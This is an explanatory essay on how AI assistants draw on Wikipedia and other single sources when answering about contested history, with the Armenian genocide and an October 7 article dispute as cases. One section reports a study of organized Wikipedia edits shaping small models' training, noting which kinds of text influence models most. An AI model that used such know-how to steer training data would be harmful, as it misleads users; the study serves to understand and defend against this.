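# AI assistants that rely on a single reference source for contested history

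## What contested history is, and what deferring to one source means

Contested history is the part of the past that scholars, states or communities still argue about. They may disagree about an event's facts, causes or name, or about what kind of event it was. People used to look up such events in an encyclopedia or choose among links from a search engine. Many now ask an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. The assistant usually gives a single prose answer, which takes a position on the dispute even if only through its choice of words.

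AI assistants' answers about contested history often rely on a single reference work, most often Wikipedia, whose volunteer editors are required to represent published views fairly and in proportion. How much this matters depends on what people are disputing and how the assistant uses the source.

### Four kinds of dispute

The killing of Armenians in the Ottoman Empire from 1915 is a useful case because it involves all four kinds of dispute. About two million Armenians lived in the empire then. According to 1914-1918-online's *Armenian Genocide* (2015), an article in a scholarly encyclopedia of the First World War, the Ottoman leadership turned on them after a disastrous winter defeat by Russia. It disarmed and killed the Armenian soldiers in its own army. It ordered Armenians out of eastern towns and villages, and soon out of the rest of the country. On 24 April 1915 it arrested leading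 Armenian politicians and intellectuals in Istanbul, most of whom died within months. Women, children and old men walked in columns towards the Syrian desert, and irregular fighters, including convicts the government had released from prison to serve, attacked them on the way.

People can dispute whether an event took place, who ordered it, or how many died. 1914-1918-online gives a conservative figure of 600,000 to 1 million Armenian dead, while other estimates run to 1.5 million. The estimates differ partly because sources disagree about how many Armenians there were beforehand. The official census counted 1.1 million in 1912, and the Armenian Patriarchate of Constantinople reported 2.1 million. The Turkish government does not deny that a great many died. *The Events of 1915 and the Turkish-Armenian Controversy over History*, from the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says the Ottoman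 state was moving people away from army supply routes and took measures for their safety. It attributes the deaths to revenge attacks, banditry, famine, epidemics and a collapsing administration, and the ministry denies that the government had a plan to kill Armenians. The factual dispute is therefore much more about orders and intentions than about whether people died.

A second dispute is about classification. Under the United Nations convention of 1948, genocide means certain acts, including killing, committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group in whole or in part. The Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs maintains that the events of 1915 meet none of the conditions for the word, and it objects to parliaments ruling on a matter that it thinks belongs to courts. The convention also dates from more than thirty years after the killings. A legal opinion that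 the International Center for Transitional Justice published in 2002 concluded that the killings were genocide but that no legal consequences followed, because the law came later. Whether the label fits the events of 1915 depends on intent, which is a question of fact on which there is evidence. The choice of label is therefore not a matter of taste in this case, though it may nearly be one for some other events.

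Historians who agree on the word genocide still disagree about why the killings happened. Some have described a long-standing plan to clear Anatolia for a Turkish nation, while others stress a clash of nationalisms or religions. According to 1914-1918-online, the policy began haphazardly and became murderous in the crisis of the war. *They Can Live in the Desert but Nowhere Else*, a Christian Century review of a book by the historian Ronald Grigor Suny, identifies as one of the main remaining debates whether the genocide was plotted for decades or arose from the circumstances of the moment.

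Most historians now think that Ottoman leaders had not planned the genocide before the war. The ministry writes that no authentic evidence exists of a "premeditated plan". The historians' claim is about when the government decided to kill, whereas the ministry denies that it ever did. Confusing one kind of dispute with another does real harm here, because an assistant could easily offer the historians' view as support for the ministry's.

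Finally, the name itself is contested. On 28 June 2026 the Israeli cabinet voted unanimously to recognize the killings as genocide. Eichner (2026) reported the vote for Israeli readers under the headline *Israeli government votes unanimously to recognize Armenian genocide*. Hürriyet Daily News' headline for Turkish readers was *Israeli gov’t OKs recognition of 1915 events as genocide*. Both headlines are accurate, but the Turkish one presents "genocide" as the Israeli government's decision and keeps "1915 events" as the name of the event. That is close to the official Turkish usage. The Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statements by Authorities of Some Countries on the Events of 1915* (2026) uses "events of 1915" throughout. Armenians also use *Medz Yeghern*, "Great Catastrophe". Anyone who writes about the subject has to choose one of these names, or some other phrase, before making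 any argument.

### Agreement among historians, dispute between states

The ministry describes the whole issue as a legitimate scholarly debate "with reputable historians on both sides", a claim that can be checked against the scholarship. Guenter Lewy, an American political scientist, is one of the dissenters. He argued in a 2006 book that the Armenians died from the conditions of the marches and from sporadic attacks, without a central plan to exterminate them. Some reviewers praised the book, but more found serious errors in it. The existence of dissenters does not mean scholars are evenly divided. Outside Turkey, according to The Christian Century, few people deny either the scale of the violence or the intent behind it, and a growing number of scholars in Turkey also accept the word genocide.

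Governments are much more divided over the genocide than historians are, for reasons that have little to do with archives. By mid-2026 some three dozen states had recognized it, which leaves most of the world's governments without a formal position. According to Eichner, Israel's vote that June ended years of caution over its ties with Turkey and Azerbaijan. The change came from diplomacy rather than from a decisive new document. An assistant that counted recognitions to judge how settled the history is would be measuring foreign policy rather than agreement among historians.

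Creanga, Dinu and Dinu (2026) draw a simpler distinction in *The Rashomon Wikipedia*, a study of how Wikipedia's language editions narrate disputed events. They separate disagreements of interpretation (was a war justified?) from contradictions of fact (how many soldiers fell?). They add that reporting both sides of a factual contradiction does not make the two claims equally valid, and that the disagreement is itself a historical fact worth telling. The same applies to 1915. The Turkish position belongs in a full account because a state has held it for a century and it affects diplomacy now, but a writer can include it without treating it as half of the evidence.

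### How an assistant produces an answer

An AI assistant runs on a language model. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next small piece of text across a very large body of writing, and training slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model after each error. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) describes these text collections as vast and often uncurated, meaning that nobody has checked whether what they say is true. Given a question about 1915, the finished model tends to continue in the way those texts would lead one to expect, but one cannot look up in it the page behind a sentence. The developer then trains the model further to answer helpfully and in a certain manner, and usually adds standing instructions.

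Many assistants also use retrieval. After a user asks a question, software searches the web or a fixed collection and copies passages from the results into the model's input before the model writes its answer. Pretraining still affects which parts of those passages the model uses and how it words them.

When an assistant retrieves a source, it can give the reader a link to it. An answer from pretraining alone has no such link, so it may follow an encyclopedia article closely without anyone being able to tell.

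### Deference, evidence and attribution

Deference means giving a source's answer on the source's authority, without weighing the evidence again. People do this with reference works all the time, often sensibly, and it isn't necessarily wrong for an assistant to do it. Deference is easily confused with two other uses of a source.

An assistant can cite a source as evidence. For example, it might cite reports by missionaries, diplomats and foreign officers who saw the columns of deported Armenians in 1915, and mention that it found them in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. Its conclusion then rests on the witnesses' reports rather than on the encyclopedia's authority. An assistant can also attribute a claim to a source without endorsing it. "The encyclopedia says that this was a genocide" is true if the encyclopedia contains that claim, whatever happened in 1915.

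The three differ in how they would respond to a change in the source. If the encyclopedia's editors replaced "genocide" with "relocation", a deferring assistant would make the same change. An assistant that used the encyclopedia for evidence would check what new evidence the editors had. An attributing assistant would report, correctly, that the encyclopedia now uses "relocation".

Attribution can also mislead, because works quote views that they reject. The opening sentence of the article in 1914-1918-online lists, among the ways historians have "explained (or excused)" the massacres, the idea that they were a justified response to Armenian subversion. The rest of the article argues against stopping there. An assistant that attributed this idea to the encyclopedia would be citing a real article but misrepresenting its position.

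### Three answers to one question

Suppose someone asks: "What happened to the Armenians in 1915, and was it genocide?" An assistant that repeats an encyclopedia might write:

> The Armenian genocide was the destruction of the Armenian population of the Ottoman Empire during the First World War. The government deported Armenians from their homes, and between 600,000 and 1 million people died in massacres or on the marches.

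This answer is clear and quick, and its main point agrees with most historians. The reader does not learn where it comes from, that the death toll is a cautious estimate, that any government objects to the word, or how much the answer depends on the choice of encyclopedia. If the assistant had used the Turkish ministry's overview instead, the same procedure would have produced an equally smooth paragraph about a wartime relocation that ended in tragedy.

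A second assistant reports several accounts:

> Most historians outside Turkey describe the deportations and massacres of Armenians as a genocide by the Ottoman government. The Turkish government accepts that many Armenians died, but says the state was relocating people from a war zone and had no plan to kill them. Estimates of the dead range from about 600,000 to 1.5 million.

The reader now knows that there is a dispute and who is on which side, but not why one side might be preferable or how these accounts were chosen over others. If the answer began with "Some historians" instead of "Most historians", it would still be true, but the reader would think the field is split. That would be false balance, which means presenting two accounts as equally supported when the evidence for them is unequal. Ortu and colleagues count false balance as one way an answer can drift towards what they call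 revisionism. Historians also use that word for ordinary reinterpretation, so "historical denial or distortion" is a safer term for an account that contradicts or hides well-documented facts.

The third assistant gives its own assessment:

> Yes, I think it was genocide. The government killed the Armenian soldiers it had disarmed, arrested the community's leaders, and deported women, children and old people even from regions far from the front. Moving civilians out of an army's way does not explain these actions, but an intention to destroy the group does. I am less sure when the leaders formed that intention.

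Of the three, only this one contains an argument, so a reader who disagrees can dispute its reasoning. It also separates what the assistant is confident about from what it is not. But it leaves out that Turkey rejects the conclusion, and a reader can't check what is behind the words "I think". The assistant has done no archival research. Its assessment comes from texts other people wrote and from the developer's training, and it may be a real weighing of the evidence or just the most common opinion in the pretraining data, stated in the first person. In the latter case, the assistant is close to deferring to a source that the reader can't see.

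### Who chooses

To ask who sets an assistant's view of 1915 is really to ask about three choices, which different people may make.

The developer does much of the choosing of sources by deciding what goes into pretraining and where the assistant searches. The company that runs the search engine does some of it by ranking pages, and a user can do it by naming a work in the question. Academic historians write 1914-1918-online, volunteers write Wikipedia, and officials of a state that is a party to the dispute write the overview on the ministry's website. Someone also decides how the assistant presents what it found, including whether it names the source, whether it mentions objections and at what length, and whether the first line reads "Armenian genocide" or "events of 1915".

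That last choice leaves more latitude than one might expect, even when every statement is accurate. The Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs points out that more Turks than Armenians died in the war and the years before it. 1914-1918-online gives the losses as shares of each population. It reports that 18 percent of Anatolian Muslims died, while about 90 percent of the Armenians were gone by the end of the war, whether dead, deported, exiled or forcibly converted. Both accounts can be true because Muslims far outnumbered Armenians. A reader who sees only the first comparison will picture a general wartime disaster, while one who sees only the second will picture the removal of a people. Even a developer with no opinion about 1915 has to decide whether the assistant will put one comparison first or include both.

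## How an encyclopedia reaches an assistant's answers

Wikipedia can shape an assistant's answer in four ways. Software can copy a passage from an article. A language model can learn from articles in pretraining. A developer can grade its models against facts taken from Wikipedia and keep the version that scores best. An assistant can also look up an article while it is answering. Readers have a fair chance of noticing copying or a lookup, but almost no chance of noticing the influence of pretraining or model selection.

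### Fixed lookup

The oldest route doesn't require a modern language model. Apple's Siri, launched on phones in 2011, and Amazon's Alexa, launched in 2014, both answered many factual questions from Wikipedia. If someone asked about Talaat Pasha, the Ottoman interior minister in 1915, the software turned the speech into text, picked out the name, found the matching entry and read out its first sentence or two, sometimes after the words "according to Wikipedia". Google began showing similar information in a box beside its search results in 2012, with a short description that often came from Wikipedia and a few facts that its software had gathered from Wikipedia and other databases.

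An assistant can answer by copying a few words from one article almost unchanged, so it passes on whatever the article contains at the moment of copying. In late May 2018, days before California's primary election, Google's information box for the California Republican Party listed "Nazism" as an ideology of the party. Google blamed vandalism on Wikipedia. That November, iPhone users who asked Siri about Donald Trump saw a picture of a penis because vandals had put one in his Wikipedia article. Volunteers usually remove vandalism quickly, but a company that has stored a copy can keep showing it after the article is fixed.

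YouTube used the same technique to put encyclopedia text next to other people's claims. In March 2018 its chief executive, Susan Wojcicki, announced that short texts from Wikipedia would appear with videos about well-known conspiracy theories, such as those about the moon landing. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, replied that it had received no advance notice. YouTube also used Encyclopaedia Britannica for these panels. Its software classified each video by its likely subject and attached the matching entry, without assessing what the video claimed. In April 2019 it attached Britannica's entry on the attacks of 11 September 2001 to live footage of Notre-Dame burning in Paris. The software had matched the footage to the wrong event, although the entry itself was fine.

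The opening sentence of an encyclopedia article on a disputed event usually gives the event's name and classification, while objections and rival estimates come further down. A smart speaker that read out only the opening left these out, a fault of lookup that is harder to notice than vandalism. The source was often visible, however, and anyone could read the rest.

### Pretraining

The developer of a language model decides how many times the model will go through each source in its training text. For example, OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, lists about 3 billion tokens (the short pieces of words that a model processes) from Wikipedia and about 410 billion from a filtered crawl of the web. Based on size alone, Wikipedia would have made up well under 1 percent of the training, but OpenAI gave it 3 percent. During training, the model went through Wikipedia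 about 3.4 times but through less than half of the web text.

Wikipedia's share of training data has shrunk as training sets have grown. *UltraBERT* (2026) describes a model that analyses text and does not chat, trained on 2 trillion tokens. The training data included Wikipedia 2.33 times and the largest collection of web pages 1.17 times, so a sentence on Wikipedia counted for about twice as much as a sentence in that collection. Even with this extra weight, Wikipedia made up only 0.5 percent of the tokens, while the web collection made up 44.1 percent.

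Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) write in *Small edits, large models* that Wikipedia gets extra weight in every known training mixture. They put the extra weight at about three times in The Pile and two to five times in RedPajama and Dolma, which are public collections of training text. But the companies behind the most popular assistants don't publish their mixtures, so nobody outside those companies can say what Wikipedia's share is in the models most people use.

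Developers give Wikipedia this weight because they regard it as good text, and that judgement also affects which other text they use. OpenAI selected web pages for GPT-3's training with a filter that had learned to recognize good writing from examples that included Wikipedia. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026), a study of how to mix sources, treats Wikipedia text and medical abstracts as high-quality sources to add to a web crawl. It judges each mixture by how well the resulting model predicts further Wikipedia and medical text.

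Developers can give other pages extra weight too. *Olmo 3* (2025), the documentation of an openly published model, gives an example in which the developers sorted web text by quality, discarded the lowest 40 percent and repeated the top 5 percent seven times. A highly rated page on an ordinary website could therefore count for more in that model than a Wikipedia article did in UltraBERT.

Wikipedia makes up half a percent of the training text, and its effect on an answer about history probably depends on how much else that text contains on the subject. Historians, journalists and governments have written extensively about the Armenian genocide, so the training text covers it in thousands of places besides Wikipedia. For a massacre in a single village, the Wikipedia article and its copies on other sites may be most of the relevant training text. In either case, the model is trained on whole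 articles but answers with a sentence that doesn't link to them.

### What 125 edits did to two small models

If pretraining carries Wikipedia's wording into a model, a change to an article should eventually change the model a little. Brazilek and colleagues tried to measure this effect using real edits by the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a loose group of volunteers who add sourced material on animal welfare to articles on restaurants, supermarkets, politicians and similar subjects. According to the paper, whose third author belongs to the group, the additions are factual and follow Wikipedia's policies, which sets them apart from covert editing on behalf of a client or a state. The study covers 125 edits across 115 articles and uses three methods.

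The first relies on a tool called TrackStar. It works out how training on a passage would change a model's parameters, the numbers adjusted in training, then does the same for a question and ranks passages by how closely the two changes align. The researchers took 36 passages that the volunteers had written and paired each with another passage from the same article, for example on the company's finances or store locations. They ran the tool on Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. For 80 questions about animal welfare, the volunteers' passages filled 68.0 percent of the top five places, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. For 90 other questions about the same companies and people, such as how many stores a supermarket has, they filled 51.7 percent.

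That result is weaker than it looks, because a paragraph about cage-free eggs should match a question about animal welfare better than one about store locations. The method also ranks only the passages the researchers supply, so it can't show that the model had ever read the edits.

For the second method, MAGIC, the researchers did train a model. They further trained Llama 3.2 1B, which has 1 billion parameters, on 236 short texts. Half were the volunteers' additions (118, after the removal of seven empty entries) and half were random pieces of Wikipedia. MAGIC then traced back through the training to estimate how much worse the model would predict a question without a given text. Because the order of the texts can affect these estimates, the researchers repeated the procedure with five different orders. In every run, the volunteers had written all ten of the most influential texts for the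 animal-welfare questions. For the other questions, they had written four to six of the top ten, about what chance would give. The difference in average influence between the volunteers' texts and the Wikipedia texts was also 6 to 30 times smaller for those questions.

Texts with specific, dated facts tended to rank highest, which is useful to know for anyone who wants to influence a model or stop others from doing so. One text that ranked high in four of the five runs describes a restaurant group's promise to phase out eggs from caged hens and a charity's criticism of the group's slow progress. Scorecard ratings and brief statements of a politician's position did not consistently rank near the top.

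In the last and simplest method, the researchers trained one copy of the small model on the 118 additions and another on the 118 random pieces, then measured how well each predicted both kinds of text. They used perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. On the animal-welfare text, the copy trained on the additions scored 8.4, which was 32 percent lower than the other copy's 12.4. The original model had scored 11.9. On the random Wikipedia text, the copy trained on the random pieces did better, scoring 11.4 against 16.1. The paper's abstract calls the animal-welfare test text "held-out", meaning that the model had not trained on it, but the methods section seems to describe testing on the same two sets of text used for training. If so, the result shows mainly that a model predicts a text better after training on it.

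This is good evidence that a small model picks up something from such passages when they make up half of a tiny training set. It is much weaker evidence about ChatGPT, because English Wikipedia has millions of articles and the volunteers changed 115. The comparison texts were about other subjects, so the study can't separate the effect of the volunteers' wording from the effect of training on any text about animal welfare. The researchers acknowledge this, and that they measured how well a model predicts text, not what a chatbot tells people.

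They nevertheless argue that the edits have "already shaped" the leading models. Their calculation compares a model trained on about 1 trillion tokens with a leading one trained on 15 trillion. They assume that developers give Wikipedia triple weight and that the model goes through the data three times. The model would then see each edit nine times as often, but in 15 times as much text, so the edit's influence would be only about 1.7 times weaker. Allowing for other uncertainties, they estimate that it is two to five times weaker. But they measured influence in a training run on 236 short texts, where each addition was 1/236 of the material. Going from that run to a full training run dilutes an edit by vastly more than two to five times. They add that news reports and campaigners' press releases repeat the same facts, which would reinforce the edits. That may be true, but a large model could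 then learn those facts even if nobody had edited Wikipedia.

The paper makes it plausible that organized editing can affect a model through pretraining, especially on a subject with little other text, but it doesn't show that these 125 edits changed any assistant's answer.

### Accuracy tests with Wikipedia as the answer key

Developers also use Wikipedia to test what a model has learned. They give the model a set of questions and score its responses against accepted answers. Users don't see these tests, only the model that the developer chose to release. Wikipedia is convenient for testing because it is free, covers almost every subject and gives sources. *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks* (2025) reviewed 30 papers that introduced such tests and found that most of the encyclopedic tests took their questions or answers from Wikipedia.

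Tests of factual accuracy use Wikipedia in different ways. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), the model completes sentences such as "The capital of France is", and the accepted answers come from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia. The test excludes a fact if either of the two things it connects, such as France and Paris, has no Wikipedia page. TruthfulQA (2022) consists of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. The researchers wrote the questions themselves and gave a supporting source for each, often a Wikipedia page. FActScore (2023) relies on Wikipedia the most. A model writes short biographies, software splits them into single claims, and the score is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports. A true claim that is missing from Wikipedia therefore lowers the score as much as a false one.

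*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, which became the best known of these tests. It has 4,326 short questions, and Wikipedia was among the sources for about 3,500 of them, or roughly 81 percent. The next most common website, Fandom, was a source for 410. Two people had to reach the same answer to each question independently, and their sources had to include at least two different websites. A third person then answered a sample of 1,000 questions, and the researchers estimated from the disagreements that about 3 percent of the test was faulty. Some of the faults came from conflicts between reputable sources, such as Wikipedia and History.com, which give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve.

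*SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a corrected version of the test, calls the original an industry standard but criticizes it for drawing on a narrow range of documents. Later tests still relied on Wikipedia, including PreciseWikiQA, which was introduced in *HalluLens* (2025). In *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues at Google tested what models know without searching, and required that Wikipedia support the answer to each of the 2,104 questions. They wanted to measure how well a model recalls its training data, and they assume that every large language model has been trained on Wikipedia. The best model in their December 2025 results, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 76.4 percent, and GPT-5 scored 55.8. These scores measure how well a model remembers facts that Wikipedia confirms, though someone who sees them in a table will take them for general accuracy.

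The habit continued in 2026, and not only in English. In November the Russian company Yandex published *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), which describes a language model and a test built partly from Russian-language online encyclopedias. Yandex chose articles that often appeared in its own search results, and a language model turned them into questions and answers. Human checkers then made sure that the questions were valid, the answers unambiguous, and both consistent with the articles. Checking that an answer matches an article is easier than checking that it is true. On most subjects an answer that matches is also true, but this may not hold for history, which is one of the subjects the test covers.

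These tests affect answers about disputed events less than one might expect from the list, because their makers try to keep disputes out. SimpleQA admits only questions with a "single, indisputable answer". "Was it genocide?" would be unlikely to qualify, as would a question about the number of Armenian dead. Questions about surrounding facts, such as dates, places and who held which office, could qualify. A developer who wants a high score has a reason to prefer models that agree with Wikipedia on these facts.

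SimpleQA's grading may matter more. An answer that names both the right footballer and a wrong one counts as incorrect, and so does a wrong guess that admits uncertainty. A model that declines to answer avoids an error but gets no credit. This is reasonable for questions about a football match, but a developer who relied heavily on such scores would favour models that commit to a single answer, which can be the wrong thing to do when an event is contested. It is unknown whether this habit spreads from easy facts to hard ones. Wei and colleagues leave open even the simpler question of whether accuracy in short answers carries over to long ones.

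### Retrieval

When an assistant searches the web, the current text of an article can affect its answer within hours or days, without any new training. Search is also the route researchers can observe best. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied it in 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and also sent the same 1,000 prompts to a model from each company.

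The model first chooses whether to search or to answer from pretraining alone. On the 1,000 prompts, GPT-5.3-chat searched 140 times and Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched 825 times. The developer's standing instructions account for part of such differences. When the researchers gave OpenAI's o4-mini the search instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, its searches fell from 634 to 478.

If the model does search, it rewrites the question as one or more short queries, and a search engine returns pages. In the donated conversations, ChatGPT received about 43 web addresses per prompt and DeepSeek about 14. The sites returned also vary by company. Reddit and YouTube were prominent in the results for ChatGPT and Grok but absent from Claude's.

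Then the model writes its answer and cites some of the pages it retrieved. ChatGPT cited 13.3 percent of them and DeepSeek 34.1 percent. Amani and colleagues split the answers into individual claims and checked each against the retrieved pages. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14 and 53 percent of the claims had support only in pages the assistant retrieved but didn't cite. Another 15 to 20 percent or more had no support in any of the pages and probably came from pretraining. An answer may therefore draw on Wikipedia without linking to it.

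In the summer of 2025, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that 82 percent of Grok's answers and 38 percent of Gemini's cited no sources. Their paper, *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, also reports that AI search tools cited 4.3 pages per answer on average, while an ordinary page of search results listed 10.3.

### How often assistants cite Wikipedia

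Published figures for Wikipedia's share of citations range from about 3 percent to about half, and they appear to conflict. The high ones come from *Answer Bubbles*, in which Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) sent 11,000 real search queries to several systems and counted how many queries led to at least one link to Wikipedia. The share was 49 percent for "Search GPT" (their name for GPT-4o-mini with web search), 28 percent for AI Overviews (the summaries Google places above its results) and 81 percent for ordinary Google results. Wikipedia was the most cited website in all three.

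The low figure, 3.2 percent, is Wikipedia's share of ChatGPT's citations in a study by Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*. They put 120 questions to ten AI search services in March 2026, and ChatGPT cited Wikipedia more than any other website.

Huang and colleagues report the share of queries that had a link to Wikipedia, while Liu and colleagues report the share of all links that went to Wikipedia. In Liu and colleagues' study, ChatGPT gave 1,512 links for 120 questions, or 12.6 each. About 48 of those links, or 3.2 percent, went to Wikipedia. If each was in a different answer, 40 percent of the answers cited Wikipedia. Search GPT gave only 3.2 links per query, and 49 percent of queries had a link to Wikipedia. If each of those queries had just one such link, Wikipedia made up about 15 percent of all links. At ChatGPT's rate of 12.6 links per query,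 the same number of Wikipedia links would have been less than 4 percent of the total.

| System | Measured by | Queries with a link to Wikipedia | Links per query | Wikipedia's share of all links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search GPT | Huang and colleagues | 49% | 3.2 | 15.3% or more |
| Google AI Overviews | Huang and colleagues | 28% | 4.0 | 7.0% or more |
| Perplexity | Huang and colleagues | 58% | 5.7 | 10.2% or more |
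| Ordinary Google results | Huang and colleagues | 81% | 9.3 | 8.7% or more |
| ChatGPT | Liu and colleagues | 40% or less | 12.6 | 3.2% |

The entries with "or more" and "or less" are calculations from the published figures. They are limits because one answer can contain several links to Wikipedia.

Google's 28 percent appears to be a share of all queries, but Google showed an AI Overview for only 57.8 percent of them. If so, the Overviews that did appear cited Wikipedia about 48 percent of the time, almost the same rate as Search GPT, although the queries that lead to an Overview are not a random sample.

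The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in the questions and the products tested. Liu and colleagues asked for product recommendations, technical details, recent news and opinions, with roughly half of the questions in Chinese. An encyclopedia is of limited use for recommending products. Huang and colleagues used factual searches that people had typed into Google around 2018. They also used a small, older OpenAI model through its programming interface, while Liu and colleagues used the public version of ChatGPT. A third study supports the low figure for current affairs. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions on politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The 25 most cited websites received 23.8 percent of all citations, and Wikipedia received 15.2 percent of those, or about 3.6 percent of the total.

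The higher figures for Wikipedia are the better guide for contested history. Huang and colleagues covered 11 subjects, and for history queries Wikipedia appeared in 93 percent of ordinary Google results. Google also added an AI Overview for 81 percent of the history queries, far more often than for sport or technology. Other encyclopedias appeared much less often. Search GPT cited Britannica for 9 percent of all queries, and some assistants have since begun to cite Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by a language model.

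Huang and colleagues estimated how far each cited page supported the claims in the answer, since counting links doesn't measure how much of an answer comes from each page. Wikipedia pages scored above the average cited page in all three AI systems, by 2.6 percentage points in Search GPT, 5.4 in Google's Overviews and 9.6 in Perplexity. Some of this difference may come from the method, which scores a page by its best-matching passage. Wikipedia articles tend to be long, so they have more passages that could match.

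Cautious words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" were 40 percent less common in Search GPT's answers than in answers from the same model without search, and 60 percent less common in Google's Overviews. Answers could therefore lose caution that an encyclopedia's editors had put into an article, though the study did not compare hedging in the answers with hedging in their sources.

In principle, readers can see more of this route than of pretraining, and they can use links to check an answer. Few do. Huang and colleagues quote a 2025 Pew Research Center study in which people clicked on a source inside Google's AI summary in only 1 percent of visits.

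### Hindi questions, English Wikipedia

The language of a question can also affect which encyclopedia an assistant relies on. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots on each day's stories from six regional BBC services, including BBC Hindi, for two weeks in February 2026. They wrote the questions in the language of the story and asked the chatbots to cite their sources. For Hindi questions, English Wikipedia was the most cited website, with 3.1 percent of citations, compared with 2.2 percent for Aaj Tak, the most cited outlet that publishes mainly in Hindi.

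The encyclopedia's share of 3.1 percent is small, but its first place is striking because these were questions about the news, for which one would expect an encyclopedia to matter little. The chatbots did worst in Hindi, with 79 percent of answers correct against 89 to 91 percent for the other five services. Suzgun and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the BBC's Hindi stories being more often about local matters, but most of it to search. The models wrote good Hindi but often failed to find the Hindi article and relied on an English source that gave different details. One question was about the share of the world's merchant sailors who are Indian. The BBC's Hindi story gave 7 percent, while English-language maritime reports gave 10 to 12, and the models answered from the English reports.

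A switch of language can change the whole account of a disputed event, which can do more harm than a wrong percentage. Wikipedia's language editions have separate editors, and Creanga, Dinu and Dinu showed that the editions sometimes describe the same event differently. Someone who asks an assistant in Hindi about the 1947 partition of India may get an answer in fluent Hindi that follows a text negotiated by the editors of the English edition.

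## Who decides what Wikipedia says about a disputed event

Volunteers write Wikipedia, most of them under pseudonyms, and it has no editor-in-chief. The Wikimedia Foundation runs the servers and raises the money. According to a draft article for The Signpost, a newspaper about Wikipedia written by its editors, the Foundation rarely intervenes directly, and when it does, it is often for legal reasons. So anyone who wants to change how English Wikipedia describes a disputed event has to persuade other volunteers, under rules that volunteers wrote.

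### The rules on content

Under the verifiability policy, editors must cite a reliable published source for any claim that someone has challenged or is likely to challenge. The ban on original research also prevents them from adding a conclusion that doesn't appear in a published source. An editor who had read the 1948 genocide convention and every casualty report from Gaza still couldn't add their own verdict to an article, only one published by a scholar, a court or a commission. An assistant that weighs the evidence itself is therefore doing what Wikipedia forbids its editors to do.

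The neutral point of view policy requires editors to represent the significant published views fairly and give each due weight, meaning space in proportion to its standing in reliable sources. The number of editors or members of the public who hold a view doesn't count. A view with hardly any support in reliable sources may get no mention except in an article about that view.

Under the same policy, editors must not state a seriously contested claim as fact or present an established fact as somebody's opinion. "Geographers say the Earth is round", for example, would suggest a doubt that doesn't exist. These two rules are in tension when an event is contested. Editors call an unattributed statement "Wikipedia's voice", and most arguments over the word "genocide" are about whether they may use the word in that voice.

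Wikipedia's account of a disputed event depends on which sources its editors consider reliable. They keep a public list rating several hundred sources they have repeatedly argued about. The New York Times has the top rating, while the Daily Mail has been near the bottom since 2017. In June 2024 editors rated the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organization that campaigns against antisemitism, as generally unreliable on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. They still accept it on antisemitism where Israel isn't involved. The administrator who assessed one of the discussions found substantial evidence that the ADL had acted as a pro-Israel advocacy group and published misinformation without retracting it. The ADL called the decision part of a campaign to delegitimize it.

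### The word "blockaded"

In February 2026 an editor added the word "blockaded" to the first sentence of the English Wikipedia article on the Hamas-led attacks of 7 October 2023, which then described the attackers as coming from "the blockaded Gaza Strip". According to The Jewish Press' *Outrage Over First Line of Wikipedia's Oct. 7 Entry* (2026), editors raised minimal objection at the time on the article's talk page, where they publicly discuss changes. Wikipedia treats silence as agreement until someone objects. The word stayed for months, and any assistant that retrieved the article in that time would have received it.

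More editors objected in August. In the objections quoted by The Jewish Press, they did not deny that there was a blockade, so a citation could not settle the dispute. According to Wikipedia's NPOV dispute page, people in such cases often assume that a true statement must also be neutral. The editors were arguing about causes. One wrote that "the word suggests justification" and might make readers imagine a complete stoppage of food and supplies. The editor who wanted to keep the word called the blockade a "defining feature" of the subject, claimed that the best sources supported this and cited the historian Rashid Khalidi. Outside Wikipedia, Alyza Lewin of the Combat Antisemitism Movement accused the editors of trying to justify the massacre.

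Under the due weight rule, editors could decide this by checking whether the leading histories of the attack mention the blockade in the opening lines, some pages later or hardly at all. In practice, people cite the sources that suit them, and one eminent historian's account doesn't show how most historians treat the blockade.

On 11 September an editor opened a request for comment, a formal discussion that editors from outside the argument can join. Only editors with accounts at least 30 days old and at least 500 edits may take part in discussions on this subject. A request for comment usually runs for about a month, and this one was still open in early October. Normally an experienced editor who took no part then writes up the result, and is supposed to judge the arguments by Wikipedia's policies rather than simply count votes.

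Editors disagree about how far neutrality limits what they can decide by consensus. In *A global standard for Neutral Point of View*, Risker (2026) presented a short common policy for Wikipedias too small to have written their own. Under the proposal, as on English Wikipedia, no agreement among editors can override neutrality. One editor commented that consensus "often ends up as a vote" and called neutrality's exemption from it mostly symbolic. That seems right for a single sentence, because editors still have to agree on whether "blockaded" breaks the principle, even if the principle itself is not negotiable.

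If editors keep undoing each other's changes, an administrator can lock the page. English Wikipedia has roughly 800 administrators, who are experienced editors with extra technical powers. They are supposed to freeze whatever text is there at the time without choosing the better version.

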